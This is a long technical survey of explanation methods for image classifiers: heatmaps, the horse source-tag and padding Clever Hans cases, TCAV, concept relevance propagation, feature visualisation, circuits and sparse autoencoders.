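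Heatmaps helped participants when a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and when it separated kinds of leaves by details that most people would not know to look for. They did not help participants understand the mistakes of a classifier trained on ImageNet. This may be because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, which was the useful information in the first two cases. If a classifier bases its answer on the right part of the image and still names the wrong animal, the location of the evidence explains little. Colin and colleagues also found that a method's score on standard tests of faithfulness poorly predicted how much it helped people.

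Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a different skill, telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Their evaluation, HIVE, had nearly 1,000 participants and covered both heatmaps and classifiers with built-in explanations that compare parts of an image with examples. In one task, participants saw an explanation for a single prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Participants tended to believe predictions that came with an explanation, even incorrect predictions, and the explanations did not differ clearly enough for them to tell right from wrong reliably.

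This is a practical danger because people often want an explanation in order to catch errors. Haufe and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, using text rather than images, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's recommendation whether or not it was correct. They also cite studies that found no relationship between showing people explanations and how well people and a model performed together. To test whether an explanation helps, a study must compare people who see it with people who see only the prediction, and with people and the model each working alone. Otherwise, an explanation can look helpful just because the model is accurate.

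People's opinions of a heatmap are weaker evidence than how well they perform with it. A radiologist may reject a correct heatmap because the network uses a pattern that medicine has not yet recognised, or accept an incorrect one because it happens to highlight the tumour. In the watermark experiments, the methods tended to highlight whatever stood out in the picture, and Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out too. A heatmap that mostly reflected brightness and edges could therefore convince an expert without showing how the network made its decision.

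## What heatmaps showed about a Fisher vector classifier and a deep network

Researchers have used heatmaps to find faults in classifiers, even though nobody can fully verify a heatmap. In one of the best-known examples, *Analyzing Classifiers* (preprint 2015, conference paper 2016), Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs.

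### The two models

Neither model learned from bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators had drawn around the objects in the photographs. In other respects the models differ widely, as Lapuschkin and colleagues describe in their 2019 analysis of the same pair:

| | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | greyscale, up to 480 pixels on the longest side | colour, 227 by 227 pixels |
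| Training photographs | PASCAL VOC 2007 | ImageNet, then PASCAL VOC 2012 |
| Division of the image | whole image, three strips and four quarters | none |

The network started from the Caffe model trained on ImageNet. To adapt it to the new classes, the researchers shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longest side and made it square by repeating the pixels at its border. They took crops from the four corners and the centre and added a mirrored copy of each, which gave 115,300 training images.

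Average precision on the test photographs, in percent, was:

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The conference version gives the Fisher vector mean as 55.99, but its figures for the 20 classes average 59.99, the mean reported in the preprint by Bach and colleagues. The researchers computed the network's mean from one central crop per photograph, the same crop they used for the heatmaps. Averaging over more crops raised the network's mean to 75.9.

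### Testing the Fisher vector heatmaps

Before interpreting the Fisher vector heatmaps, Bach and colleagues checked them with a variant of pixel flipping. They replaced local descriptors instead of pixels, because changing one pixel alters every descriptor whose patch contains it. Blurring a patch could also make it look like water or sky, which would be evidence for another class.

The test covered all 5,774 cases in which the classifier had correctly reported a class. For each case, a program replaced the 10,000 most relevant descriptors, in batches of 100, with random descriptors drawn from the mixture of Gaussians, and recorded the new score after each batch. Five repetitions gave 28,870 perturbation traces, each a record of how one score changed during the replacements. The score fell faster when the program replaced descriptors in order of relevance than when it chose them at random.

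Drawing replacements from the mixture partly addresses the objection that pixel flipping produces images unlike any in the training data. But a random order is a weak baseline, and the test does not check the last step of the explanation, from descriptors to pixels.

### Horses and the source tag

The two models were almost equally accurate on horses, but their heatmaps were very different. In one photograph, the network's relevance was on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's relevance was almost all in the bottom left corner, where a small line of text named the picture's source.

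About a fifth of the horse photographs have such a tag, at the bottom or bottom left, because they come from the same online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used PASCAL VOC 2007 as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags. The tags are as common in the test photographs as in the training photographs, so a classifier that relies on them still scores well on the test.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to confirm this. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's score and heatmap hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had found no horse in the original picture but detected one after the tag was added.

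The heatmap suggested what to edit, but these edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone because they change the suspected cue and little else. The paper shows only a few edited pictures, but a comparison across the test set is consistent with them. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it, and the network did not.

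The two papers disagree about how removing the tag affects the Fisher vector heatmap. Bach and colleagues report that it "completely changes" the heatmap, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the relevance at the tag disappears and the rest stays the same. Both could be right if the program rescaled the colours after the strongest values were gone.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. A Clever Hans predictor gets the right answer from a cue that happens to accompany it in the data. But the tag can't account for all of the classifier's success with horses, since four fifths of the horse photographs don't have one.

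### Boats, aeroplanes and sheep

To recognize boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the water. In photographs taken from above the waterline, boats below the horizon often had negative relevance because they hid part of the water. A person standing in front of the water had negative relevance for the same reason. The deep network's relevance followed the outlines of the boats. Averaged over many photographs, the Fisher vector heatmap was strongest at the bottom, where water usually is, while the network's was strongest in the middle.

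Bach and colleagues predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water. They did not test this on a collection of such photographs, but Lapuschkin and colleagues later tried a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the network. The Fisher vector classifier's output showed strong evidence against a boat, and it classified the picture as "aeroplane".

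The mistake is understandable, because this classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by a smooth, empty background in the top half of the picture. It could locate this background because it computes separate Fisher vectors for strips and quarters of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that this division, which engineers introduced to improve accuracy, also encouraged the classifier to rely on the water at the bottom and the tag in the corner.

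For sheep, by contrast, the network was about 24 percentage points more accurate than the Fisher vector classifier. On two example photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was on the wool, with some positive relevance on the grass and negative relevance on a human face. The network's relevance was along the edge of the sheep, with none on the wool, the grass or the face. Bach and colleagues concluded that the network did better mostly because it could model the exact shape of a sheep. The heatmaps are the only evidence for this conclusion, unlike the one about the tag.

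### Measuring the use of context

To compare the models across whole classes, Bach and colleagues defined the outside-inside relevance ratio:

μ = [(1/|P_out|) · Σ R_q] / [(1/|P_in|) · Σ R_p]

Here P_out is the set of pixels q outside the object's bounding box, P_in is the set of pixels p inside it, and |P| is the number of pixels in a set P. The 2019 paper specifies that the ratio includes only pixels with positive relevance. The ratio is therefore the average positive relevance of a pixel outside the box, divided by the average inside it. A ratio near 0 means the relevance is concentrated on the object, and a ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal.

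The ratio can be below 1 even when most of the relevance lies outside the object. Suppose 20,000 pixels inside the box have an average relevance of 0.02 and 80,000 pixels outside it have an average of 0.01. The ratio is 0.5, but the relevance adds up to 400 inside the box and 800 outside.

The table lists the average ratio for each class, starting with the classes in which the Fisher vector classifier exceeds the network by the most:

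| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Potted plant | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Cow | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Cat | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| TV monitor | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Bus | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Motorbike | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Dining table | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.23 |
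| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Train | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Bottle | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Person | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Bach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the Fisher vector classifier generally uses more context, and that deep networks "base their decision on the actual object". The first statement is true on average, but the network has the higher ratio in 8 of the 20 classes. The mean ratio is 0.43 for the Fisher vector classifier and 0.30 for the network, and most of this difference comes from boats, aeroplanes and birds, which usually appear against water or sky. Without those three classes, the means are 0.36 and 0.33. The second statement is too strong, because the network's ratio is 0.5 or more for chairs, sofas and dining tables. These objects often appear in the same photographs, and the network had apparently learned to count one as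 evidence for another.

The ratios are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers used the epsilon rule for the Fisher vector classifier and the alpha-beta rule for the network. Spreading relevance evenly over patches pushes some of it across the edge of the bounding box, which tends to raise the Fisher vector classifier's ratio.

The reason the models differ is also uncertain. Bach and colleagues propose that the Fisher vector classifier uses context to make up for its lack of depth. Their comparison of three networks on ImageNet fits this explanation, since GoogleNet, the deepest and most accurate, used the least context. But they point out that these networks also differ in their types of layers. Lapuschkin and colleagues add an explanation unrelated to depth. The deep network had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with classes such as "zebra"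 and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), while the Fisher vector classifier had only the small PASCAL collection, in which a tag was a good way to recognise a horse. Training both kinds of model on the same photographs would help separate these explanations, but neither paper did this.

### Grouping heatmaps into strategies

Someone who inspects heatmaps one at a time can easily miss a cue that appears in only a few photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps for one class into groups:

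1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 values.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most similar to it.
4. Calculate from the links how many separate groups there are.
5. Let a person look at each group and decide what its heatmaps have in common.

For the fourth step, the links form a matrix W, in which the entry for two heatmaps is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise. D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap. The program computes the eigenvalues of the matrix

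L = D − W

which is called the graph Laplacian. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose there are four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which makes classes with different numbers of photographs comparable.

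For the Fisher vector classifier, the method separated the horse photographs into four groups, which the researchers interpreted as four strategies:

- recognising a horse and rider
- recognising a source tag in an upright photograph
- recognising wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping
- recognising a source tag in a wide photograph.

Neither the photographs nor the network's heatmaps fell into such distinct groups, so the grouping reflects the Fisher vector classifier's behaviour and not just the photographs.

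The source tag accounts for two groups because the method compares heatmaps position by position, and shrinking portrait and landscape photographs to the same square puts the tag in different places. For the same reason, the method would probably miss a tag that appeared in a different place in every photograph. It also uses only heatmaps, so it can't correct errors in them.

### Aeroplanes and image padding

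Using spectral relevance analysis, the researchers also found a fault in the network that they had missed when they looked through heatmaps of all 20 classes. In one small group of aeroplane photographs, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges, where the researchers had repeated the border pixels as padding to make wide photographs square. Aeroplanes usually appear against a clear sky, so their padding is a smooth blue band.

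To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the photographs square in other ways and compared the average "aeroplane" score with the score for the usual padding. For photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the score:

- Random noise lowered it the most.
- A random plain colour lowered it less than noise did.
- Sky blue lowered it less than either a random colour or cropping the photograph to a square.

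Noisy borders may have lowered the "aeroplane" score partly because the network was not trained on images with such borders. This makes it harder to explain why a plain border of a suitable colour raised the score for photographs without aeroplanes. Padding at the top and bottom also had a larger effect than padding at the sides, as expected if the network had learned from photographs of the sky.

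According to the relevance ratio, though, the network used the least context for aeroplanes, with a value of only 0.09. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that the network responds to the padding consistently but does not depend mainly on it. The average can also be low even if a few photographs have high ratios. For example, nine photographs at 0.05 and a tenth at 0.45 would average 0.09. The ratio also averages over all the relevant pixels outside the box, so a narrow band can have strong relevance without raising it much.

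The network therefore used the aeroplanes, but it also used a cue that the researchers had introduced by padding its input photographs. The Fisher vector classifier could not have learned this cue because it accepts photographs of any shape and needs no padding.

### Outlines, shape and texture

The conclusion that the network recognises sheep by their shape has a different weakness. A sheep's outline is also where wool meets grass, and a heatmap does not show which of these the network used. A network that recognised short pieces of woolly edge, in any arrangement, could produce the same heatmap as one that recognised the whole outline.

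The explanation method may also be biased towards outlines. In the watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues, the alpha-beta rule gave more importance to whatever stood out, much as an edge detector does, and the same rule produced the network's heatmaps. This bias can't fully explain the outlines, because GoogleNet's heatmaps contained far fewer irrelevant edges than those of the other two ImageNet networks.

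In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. They made pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of an aeroplane filled with the texture of clocks, and recorded which class people and networks chose. While people mostly chose by shape, the networks mostly chose by texture, which is close to the opposite of what the sheep heatmaps had suggested.

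Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this result. They raise three objections to the pictures and the procedure:

- The "texture" often contained colours and recognisable parts of objects, so choosing its class did not prove that a network relied on texture.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, so there was more of it than of the shape.
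- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories, and their 20 human participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second. To disrupt shape, they cut the photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline but leaves large parts intact, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges.

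A ResNet50, a common convolutional network, kept 83% of its accuracy with the 3 by 3 grid and 80% with smoothed textures. With the 6 by 6 grid it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of an object's parts. This reliance also depends on training, since the same network kept 62% of its accuracy with the 6 by 6 grid after training with more modern methods.

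These figures do not compare shape and texture on equal terms. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose less accuracy from smoothing just because smoothing removes less. There is good evidence that the ResNet50 relied on local shape, but weaker evidence that it relied little on texture.

The 3 by 3 grid result is most relevant to the sheep. A network that keeps 83% of its accuracy after its pictures are cut up and rearranged can usually classify them without the complete outline. (BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches, are designed to work entirely without it.) Bach and colleagues studied an older network, and nobody ran this test on it, but their heatmaps are as consistent with recognition by local pieces of edge as with recognition by the "exact shape" of a sheep. Shuffling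 pieces of the sheep photographs could have distinguished between these two explanations, as removing the tag did for the horses.

### Clever Hans effects in newer models

Many newer image models learn without class labels. They turn each image into a list of numbers called a representation, and others then train small classifiers on these lists. A misleading cue in the representation can therefore affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues with BiLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation from explaining class scores to explaining why a model represents two images as similar. It divides their similarity among pairs of features, one from each image.

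The medical example used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images. The researchers combined 2,597 chest X-rays from an older collection without COVID-19 with 535 from a newer collection that included COVID-19 cases, and trained a classifier on the model's representations. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, weighting both classes equally. It classified every X-ray from the older collection correctly, but reached only 75.2% on the newer one, where it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had writing on them, which is much the same fault as relying on the source tag to recognize horses.

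General-purpose models had similar problems. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to give different crops of one photograph similar representations, represented pictures of fish as similar because of the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues then measured accuracy on pictures in which the cue no longer helped to predict the class:

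| Model | Task | Original pictures | Cue no longer helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | eight kinds of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% (logo added to every picture) |
| SimCLR | sixteen kinds of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% (only pictures with people) |
| Barlow Twins | sixteen kinds of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% (only pictures with people) |

Most of the drop seems to be due to the cues rather than to the new pictures being harder, because a network trained with labels was generally more stable on those pictures. The drops are fairly small, so these models also used features of the trucks and fish, or of their surroundings, that still predicted the class.

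Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the training methods than to the data. Text often helps CLIP match a picture with its caption, and a person in the middle of a photograph is likely to appear in several crops of it. CLIP relied on the truck logo, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins did not, even though all three models represented the same pictures.

The same problem occurs in anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal products look like and then looks for defects. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found it in at least some cases for every model it examined, although combining several models reduced it. One model that Kauffmann and colleagues tested has no layers and measures how far a picture is from the most similar pictures of normal products by adding up squared pixel differences. Relevance propagation showed that much of its score in the background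 came from very fine detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which removes such detail, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

Anyone can follow each step of this model's formula, but the formula doesn't show that the score depends on how a program resized the pictures. Faults of this kind come from the combination of a model and its data, so they can occur in simple models as well as deep networks.

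Kauffmann and colleagues tried to correct CLIP's representation instead of each classifier built on it. They identified and removed the features in an early layer that responded most strongly to text.

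## From regions to concepts: reading the features inside a model

To correct CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues had to find the features inside it that responded to text. A pixel heatmap can't identify such features because it only shows where the evidence for a class is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises bird species. Its heatmap for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, is strongest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. The network could have relied on the stripe's colour, the stripe's shape or the eye. Heatmaps for other birds also nearly always highlight the head or upper body, so they hardly explain how the network tells the species apart.

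A feature here is any quantity a model computes between the pixels and the score, such as the output of one neuron or a weighted sum of several outputs. A concept is a property a person can name, such as "striped". Researchers use several methods to try to match features to concepts.

### What the Gaussians in a Fisher vector stand for

In a Fisher vector classifier, the obvious features to name are the Gaussians, which serve as visual prototypes. *Understanding the Fisher Vector* (Novotný, Larlus and colleagues, 2015) studied them in an object detector, which scores many candidate rectangles in an image instead of the whole image. The detector used 64 Gaussians and computed one Fisher vector for the whole rectangle and one for each cell of a 4 by 4 grid.

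The detector assigns each patch to exactly one Gaussian. The researchers scored single patches with the weights that the detector had learned for one class and one cell. For a descriptor with only one number, and leaving out constant factors and normalisation, this score is

s = a·u + b·(u² − 1)

where u is the distance from the Gaussian's mean in standard deviations, and a and b are learned weights. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0 for buses, and a = 0 and b = −1 for motorbikes. A patch exactly on the prototype (u = 0) then scores 0 for "bus" and 1 for "motorbike", while a patch at u = 2 scores 2 and −3. The same Gaussian therefore helps to detect typical patches for one class and unusual patches for the other.

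Novotný and colleagues found that, in real photographs, the patches that scored highest within one Gaussian changed with the class and the grid cell, so no single name would fit the Gaussian. They also collected the 36 highest-scoring patches for various combinations of Gaussian, class and cell. All of these patches, which the researchers call fragments of parts, came from correct detections, but it was very hard to tell which part of the object they showed.

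They suggest that the grid cells, which combine many fragments, act as the detector's parts. To support this, they took the 200 highest-scoring motorbike detections, sorted the contents of each cell into six groups by their Fisher vectors, and averaged the pictures in each group. The averages looked like various pieces of motorbikes. This is weak evidence, because a cutout from a correctly detected motorbike shows a piece of a motorbike whatever the detector relied on. The grid was also chosen by engineers rather than learned by the model.

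In a more encouraging experiment on four classes, the researchers could discard about 80% of the patches with little loss of accuracy, starting with those whose scores were closest to zero. They could also remove half of the Gaussians, counted separately for each cell, if they retrained the detector afterwards. An explanation could therefore leave out most of the patches, but those that matter would still be unnamed fragments.

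### Testing a network for a named concept

In a deep network, people can start from a concept and look for a matching feature. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", an analyst would:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
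2. Run them all through the network and record the outputs of every neuron in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of outputs. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector v, which points from "not striped" to "striped".
4. For each zebra photograph, measure how the zebra score h changes if the layer's outputs a move slightly in that direction:

S = ∇h(a) · v

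The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Suppose the layer has two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the slopes of the zebra score are 3 and 1 for one photograph, S is 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.6. If they are 2 and −2 for another, S is −0.4. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score does not depend on the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets the highest possible score.

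A meaningless set of pictures also produces a vector, which can score high by chance. If the rest of the network were exactly linear, the slopes would be the same for every photograph, so every direction, even a random one, would score either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogleNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed.

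With thirty pictures of each concept from a search engine, TCAV also confirmed the connection between dumbbells and arms that researchers at Google had noticed in generated pictures. Kim and colleagues then tested TCAV on a problem with an approximately known answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the captions were correct. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps instead identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

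The main objection to TCAV is that the analyst chooses the concept and its name. TCAV can't reveal a cue that nobody thought to test, and the vector represents whatever distinguishes the chosen pictures, even if that differs from the concept's name. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because CEOs often wear suits and ties.

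Suppressor variables cause a further difficulty, because v is a list of classifier weights. Suppose that one neuron's output is the amount of stripes plus noise, and the output of another, the suppressor variable, is the noise alone. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second output from the first, so v is about (0.71, −0.71). If the zebra score is the first output plus twice the second, S is about 0.71 − 2 × 0.71 = −0.71 for every photograph, which suggests that stripes count against zebras. But adding stripes to a picture would raise the first output and leave the second unchanged, so the zebra score would rise. Repeating the procedure 500 times would not reveal the error, since each run would give roughly the same vector.

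### Splitting a heatmap by feature

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, starts from the network's own features and explains a single prediction. It is layer-wise relevance propagation with a mask. The program chooses some neurons in a layer and lets relevance pass down only through them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

Here mⱼ is 1 for a chosen neuron and 0 for any other. In the earlier network with two pixels and two rectified units, the basic rule gave relevances of 7 and −2. Masking one unit at a time splits them:

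| Relevance passes through | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second unit only | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Both units | 7 | −2 | 5 |

The ordinary heatmap shows only that the second pixel counted against the class. The masked heatmaps show that it counted for the class through one unit and against it through the other.

In a convolutional network, the method masks whole channels. A channel is the set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. To find out what a channel detects, the method collects the photographs in which the channel was most relevant to a class and crops them to the relevant area. Achtibat and colleagues prefer this to the usual practice of collecting the photographs that activate the channel most strongly, because a channel can respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the score.

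For the northern flicker, the most relevant channels seemed to detect dots on the body, a red spot, black eyes and stripes on the wings. The dots contributed most, although the ordinary heatmap was strongest on the head. The researchers acknowledge that they based these labels on their own "subjective understanding" of the example pictures.

The name given to a channel can easily be too narrow. In another network, channel 361 in a late layer responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe, and it was also relevant for photographs of whistles, mops and can openers with similar watermarks. The network used the same channel for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so the name "watermark detector" would be incomplete, and removing the channel to stop the network relying on watermarks could harm correct predictions. The network still recognised the safe when the 20 channels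 most relevant to the watermark were set to zero, so it had other evidence too.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. Groups of 25 participants judged whether a black border around a picture had influenced a network's prediction:

| Explanation | Correct if the border mattered | Correct if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89% | 73% |
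| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

This is a clear advantage, but the participants knew which cue to look for. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, though they did little better than chance.

The method also has the weaknesses of the propagation rules it uses. For example, under the z⁺-rule the heatmap hardly depends on where the relevance starts, so two channels in a late layer could have similar heatmaps even if they detect different things.

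### Generated pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation is another way to find out what a unit detects. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's output. The finished picture contains only patterns that raise the output, whereas a photograph that produces a strong output also contains things that don't affect it.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that these pictures can be completely misleading. They added units to a trained network so that one of them, A, responded to feathers in photographs but produced a picture of a doughnut. This needs a unit F that detects feathers, a unit D that detects doughnuts, and a small classifier E whose output is 1 for photographs and 0 for generated pictures. With a very large number k, the design amounts to

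B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The researchers used these rectified units as switches throughout the last layer and could give every class the visualisation of another class, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Few developers would sabotage their own networks this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified one. They generated a picture for each class and compared the neurons it activated with those activated by photographs of the class. In the first two thirds of the network, the neurons activated by a generated cat matched those activated by cat photographs no better than the neurons activated by a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza did. The match improved only in the last third. They tested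 only one visualisation method, and only on units in the last layer.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function is largest and smallest generally isn't enough to predict its other values. This is true even of linear models with two inputs. If both pixels range from 0 to 1, the models 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both largest when both pixels are 1 and smallest when both are 0, so their visualisations are identical. For the image (1, 0), however, the first model gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Predicting every value is a demanding standard, since a visualisation could be informative about most photographs without determining the response to all of them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest ideas about a unit but not to confirm them, and advise combining it with other methods.

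### Circuits

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) combined several methods to study InceptionV1, also known as GoogleNet, and then read the weights between its features. They call a group of features and the weights connecting them a circuit.

Their most carefully tested features are curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curves in a particular orientation. The generated pictures, photographs and artificial drawings that produced strong responses all showed curves. When the researchers rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation took over. The weights also fit this description. Each detector had positive weights, arranged along a curve, for simpler curve detectors of a similar orientation, and negative weights for those of the opposite orientation.

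*Zoom In* reports that setting such weights by hand can produce similar responses. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares hand-made curve neurons with learned ones on artificial curves and finds that they respond similarly over a range of sizes and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a picture, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. Olah and colleagues concede that the detectors may occasionally respond to something else, and that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

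The car detector, a neuron in a later layer, shows how the network combines parts. It has positive weights for windows at the top of the area it covers and for wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary, also lists the car body among its parts. A simplified version with two parts could be

car = max(0, windows at top + wheels at bottom − 1)

If the windows and wheels are each present (1) or absent (0), the output is 1 when both are present and in the right places, and 0 otherwise. An upside-down car gives 0 because its parts are in the wrong places. The windows and wheels interact, but the interaction is easy to understand because there are few parts and each has a name.

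In 2015, Bach and colleagues assumed that classifiers contain structured reasoning that people can't yet read. The car detector is direct evidence of this, at least in one network. Its weights also show where wheels activate the detector, so we can answer for cars the question that the heatmaps left open for sheep.

### Units with several meanings

Many neurons can't be named so easily. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The pictures that activate it show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shared feature. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

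Olah and colleagues found how some of these neurons arise. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate neuron for cars. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it lets the network represent more features than it has neurons.

Suppose that neuron A detects dogs facing left, neuron B detects dogs facing right, and a car activates both:

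| Picture | A | B | max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Two dogs facing opposite ways | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A unit in the next layer can recover the car feature with the formula in the last column, even though no single neuron stands for cars. The formula is wrong only for the two dogs, so the arrangement works well if such pictures are rare. In a layer with n neurons, at most n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A large layer can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at once.

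The superposition hypothesis holds that networks generally store features this way. If it is right, interpreting single neurons, or single channels as in concept relevance propagation, is often the wrong approach.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a small additional network that people train on the outputs of one layer of the model they want to explain. An encoder turns the layer's outputs, e, into a much longer list of feature values, z, and a decoder turns this list back into an approximation of e:

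z = max(0, W·(e − c) + b)
ê = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

W, b and c are learned numbers. Each d is a direction in the layer, and together the directions form the dictionary. In the original design, training minimises

‖e − ê‖² + λ · (|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards sparsity, meaning that most feature values are zero for any one image, and λ sets the balance between the two.

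As a side effect, the penalty shrinks feature values, sometimes to zero. If a layer contains a single feature of strength s, the best value of z is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.8, one of strength 0.3 shrinks to 0.1, and one of strength 0.1 becomes zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) cites this suppression of weak features as a drawback of early sparse autoencoders. A top-k autoencoder instead keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

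This objective doesn't require the features to make sense to people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether they do. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision models: an ordinary vision transformer, DINOv2 (which learns without labels) and SigLIP (which learns from images paired with text). Their user survey included feature number 9,948, so at least one dictionary had nearly ten thousand features.

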